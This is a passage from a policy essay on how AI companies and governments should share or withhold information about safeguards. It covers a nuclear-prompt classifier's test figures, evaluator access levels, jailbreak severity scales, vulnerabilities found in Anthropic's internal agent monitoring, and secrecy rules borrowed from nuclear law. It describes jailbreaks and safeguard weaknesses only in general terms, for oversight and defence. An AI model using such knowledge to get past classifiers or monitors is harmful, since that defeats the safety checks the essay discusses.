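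The NNSA had to protect classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The agency therefore prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

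In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed dangerous prompt, about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous (3.8% ÷ 5.2%). If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

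In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Another system reviewed several flagged conversations together and identified these as harmless. Because Anthropic published the test figures, outsiders can see why the perfect score on harmless prompts was weak evidence, without seeing any of the NNSA's indicators.

The list of indicators is a strong candidate for secrecy. Anthropic first used the classifier to monitor a percentage of traffic, so users would learn little about it by testing. The physics of nuclear weapons doesn't change, so the indicators could remain useful for decades. A weapon-maker might learn from them what to avoid saying, and perhaps which steps the government considers most important. Most other people would lose little by not seeing the list.

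Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which legal category protects the information. One possibility is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which PolicyRisk's *DOE Nuclear Information Protection* describes as sensitive information that could enable nuclear sabotage or help someone make a nuclear weapon. This category is based on section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It could do this without sharing the list. If each developer has to work with the NNSA, the agency can still decide who receives the list.

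The public loses something from the secrecy around this project. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic did not disclose what the early tests found. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards the classifier as security theatre. She argues that it is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*.

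One reply to Khlaaf is that a model might help by assembling public information. In 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources, and the government classified the result, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. But without the test results, outsiders can't judge whether Claude could do anything comparable, so they can't settle the argument.

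The NNSA already had the secret and could choose which companies to tell. With most jailbreaks, the company or an outside researcher has the secret and the government wants to learn it. The nuclear list is therefore a good precedent for warnings that agencies give AI companies, perhaps including similar lists for biological weapons, but it is less useful for the other items in the table.

AI testing may also need information about nuclear plants. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Research Update Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises discussions in which experts said that AI's nuclear risks were difficult to assess without highly classified information. It suggests concentrating on an earlier step, the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites and materials. But judging whether a model's advice on breaking into a plant is accurate requires knowing how the plant is guarded, and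 many of those details are SGI.

### What outside evaluators should see

Even where the public shouldn't see safeguard information, someone outside the company needs to check it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators one of three levels of information.

| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
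|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, types of incident the company tracks and known vulnerabilities | Thresholds, design and performance figures | Direct access to the classifiers, plus safety training data, including attack prompts |
| The company's own tests | General statements, such as whether its results conflict with the evaluator's | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports, transcripts of attacks and analyses of how well the safeguards work |

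The company could give minimal information for a small update and comprehensive information for a model with much greater abilities. Charnock and colleagues combine these levels with increasing access to the model. At the lowest level of access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, while at the highest they can inspect its internal workings.

The suggested handling rules are more flexible than the nuclear ones. A company could give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, record which files they open, or let them read documents only at its offices. It would apply a need-to-know test, showing them only what their work requires. Leaks are unlikely, according to the paper, but evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

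Evaluators also need time to use what they receive, such as a full set of attack transcripts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that companies use internally, for example to write code or do AI research. It distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains a model to follow certain principles rarely exposes a specific weakness, but describing its monitoring system might. The paper therefore recommends publishing a general summary and sharing the details confidentially with regulators and trusted evaluators.

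This distinction isn't always clear, because a classifier's constitution states general principles but also determines what the classifier blocks. Anthropic still published a detailed list of the hacking requests that Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and this apparently didn't make the classifiers easy to bypass.

Confidential access can help researchers find vulnerabilities in AI safeguards. With such access, David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this monitoring publicly in an appendix, which includes a section on the monitoring's limitations.

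The proposal still lets companies decide what to make public, at least for now, and outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models behind it. A company that expects to publish its failings may also look less closely for them. Confidential review reduces that temptation, but only if the reviewers can insist on seeing the evidence.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Companies and governments need some agreement on how dangerous a jailbreak is to decide how much to protect information about it. They had none when the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic has since worked on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using advanced models to find software flaws before attackers do. It outlined the scale on June 30 and, after Fable 5's return, published a fuller version that it still labels an early draft.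 The scale uses four criteria and covers only jailbreaks used for hacking.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

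Raters add the four scores to get a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign level 0. The Amazon technique would presumably score at or near zero, because weaker models could do the same work. Raters can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think it is too low, for example because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another unfixed one.

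The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is now, which is different from how useful it would be to keep it secret. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability, but it is too late for secrecy to reduce the danger much. The best candidates for secrecy would score high on the other three criteria and low on discoverability.

The discoverability score also combines how hard a jailbreak is to find with whether its discoverer keeps it confidential. According to Anthropic, a technique scores zero if a trusted person reports it and keeps it confidential, but gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. If a student finds a jailbreak in an afternoon and reports it in confidence, either score could apply, even though another student might find it the next day. A company could therefore make a weakness look less serious by persuading its discoverer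 to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

CNAS proposes different criteria. Its scale rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the results are, and whether it works only for a single question or also over long conversations and tasks. The score also depends on how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so an easy jailbreak shouldn't get a low score just because one person kept it secret.

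The two proposals also differ over who should do the scoring. CNAS would have government agencies do it, whereas companies now generally grade reports about their own models. Gleave and Barton-Cooper support the work on a shared scale but warn that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand testing. They would let an independent expert hear appeals.

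### What to borrow from the older rules

The nuclear exclusion for features the public can easily discern would be especially useful for AI. A similar rule could exclude any weakness that a competent outsider can find cheaply through an ordinary account. An agency might measure this using estimates like FAR.AI's of how much it costs to find a jailbreak. If a jailbreak cost $58 to find, that weakness would get no protection, and the company would have to improve its safeguards before it could rely on secrecy.

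The protection for uncorrected flaws would need little change. When a company fixes a jailbreak, someone should check whether it works on other models before publishing the details, much as the NRC considers other plants with similar equipment. The need-to-know test could also work if it depends on a person's job and includes evaluators and engineers at other affected companies.

Secrecy rules for AI safeguards would generally have to include fixed expiry dates, which nuclear and aviation law rarely set. Protection for a classifier's threshold could end when the company replaces the classifier, and protection for an unfixed jailbreak could end after 90 days unless a reviewer extends it.

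Other parts of the older rules wouldn't fit. SGI mostly concerns particular sites, whereas an AI rule would have to cover information about a classifier or jailbreak wherever it is held. Requiring stand-alone computers would also be impractical, because engineers need to test and repair classifiers on systems that handle live traffic. Even the NRC wants to stop requiring them for SGI.

A single national authority would be just as hard to copy, because an American agency couldn't decide what British or European authorities may demand. The rule would need to let several governments receive the same information.

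### A new law, contracts or publication

The best argument for a new statute is that it could bind people who never signed a contract with the company and require companies to show inspectors the information they withhold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

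However, a secrecy statute could silence the outsiders who find many of the weaknesses. If Congress copied the nuclear duty on anyone who "acquires" protected information, a student who jailbroke a chatbot at home might break the law by discussing it. The aviation rules would be safer to copy because they apply only to listed groups of people. They would leave the student free to publish a dangerous jailbreak, but a broader law would probably deter honest researchers more than criminals in other countries.

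Contracts are quicker to introduce and can cover a tester in London as easily as one in California. A company can also update the terms for new testers as its safeguards change, but it has little reason to choose terms that expose its own failures. Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks covers even those the company has already fixed. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to the developer.

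Voluntary cooperation with the government can also depend on commercial interests. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were offering ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A future administration could change its requests or stop making them.

A law could improve these contracts without creating a new category of secret information. For example, it could stop companies from enforcing agreements that bar researchers from warning the government or another affected developer, and it could limit how long researchers must stay silent. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want companies to adopt similar terms voluntarily, and Anthropic has already done so for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5.

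Publishing more would reduce the need to trust companies or officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept what AI produces entirely on "institutional faith". Companies could publish how often their safeguards fail, how long fixes take and how past weaknesses worked. Researchers could then compare companies, and other developers could learn from their mistakes.

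A company that withholds a harmless fact can release it later, but it can't take back a jailbreak that thousands of people have copied. Details that look harmless separately might also reveal a weakness when someone combines them, which is why the NRC checks for this before it releases a document. These risks are a good reason to wait before publishing a working prompt or detailed test results. They are a much weaker reason to hide an overall failure rate, which shows that a safeguard sometimes fails but not how to make it fail.
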